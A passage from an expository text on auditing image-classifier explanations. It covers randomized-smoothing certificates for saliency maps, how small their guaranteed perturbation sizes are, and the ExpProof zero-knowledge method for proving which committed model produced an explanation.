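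Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. A pixel counts as certainly important if it is among the top $K$ per cent in enough of the noisy copies, and as certainly unimportant if it is outside the top $K$ per cent in enough of them. Otherwise the method abstains. The auditor can then see which parts of the map are secure, which a single overlap figure can't show.

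The certified perturbations are extremely small. Both papers measure the total size of a perturbation by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a sense of this scale. A size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and spreading each perturbation evenly over them gives these figures:

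| | Total size | Change per value, in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Anani and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| An attack that changes every value by 8 | 12.2 | 8 |

The truck attack could be more than 100 times as large as any change these certificates cover. An ordinary image file stores values in whole steps, so a change of size 0.10 allows about 650 of the 150,528 values to change by one step each.

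Adding more noise would extend the guarantee, since the certified size in the pixel method is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of noisy copies that have to agree. Anani and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, which gives 0.10. To reach 12.2 with the same $\tau$, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 18, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Nothing of the photograph would be left.

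Even at 0.10, many maps fail. Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers with 100 photographs. On ResNet-18, they could certify almost none of the pixels in pixel-level maps from the simple gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did best. All the methods were more robust at the network's last spatial layer, where Grad-CAM normally works.

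One test of whether the certified pixels were in sensible places used a grid of four photographs of different classes. It measured how many of the pixels certified as important for one class fell on the photograph of that class. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the simple gradient and guided backpropagation had very high certification rates, but their certified pixels fell on the right photograph no more often than chance. Their maps showed almost the same grid-like pattern every time.

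These certificates cover only changes to the image. If a developer trains a network to highlight the cloud in every photograph, that false map may be very stable and easy to certify. Baniecki and Biecek mention recent work that also certifies explanations against changes to the weights, provided the weights stay within a given set. They list no clear defence against backdoors that alter explanations.

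### Proving which model a map came from

A company may have to explain its decisions while keeping its model secret. An outsider then can't compute the map, and the company could send one made from a different model. *ExpProof* (2025), by Yadav and colleagues, uses cryptography to address this problem.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When it later gives someone an explanation, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation came from running the agreed method on the committed model and that person's data. The recipient can verify this without learning anything else about the weights. If the same commitment also covers the decision, the company can't use one model to decide and another to explain.

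*ExpProof* supports versions of LIME for both neural networks and random forests. The same principle could apply to a gradient map, since that is also a fixed calculation on the weights and the image. The agreement would have to specify the baseline, any random noise and the method for drawing the heatmap, or the company could still pick the most flattering result.

The proof guarantees only that the company did the calculation correctly. It doesn't detect an altered photograph, because the calculation on that photograph is correct too. It also doesn't help if the company manipulated the model before committing to it. The classifier that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME could come with a valid proof for every misleading explanation. A company that had committed to the truck classifier $2t + 10(c - 0.5b)$ could prove that the cloud gets 88 per cent of the gradient map.
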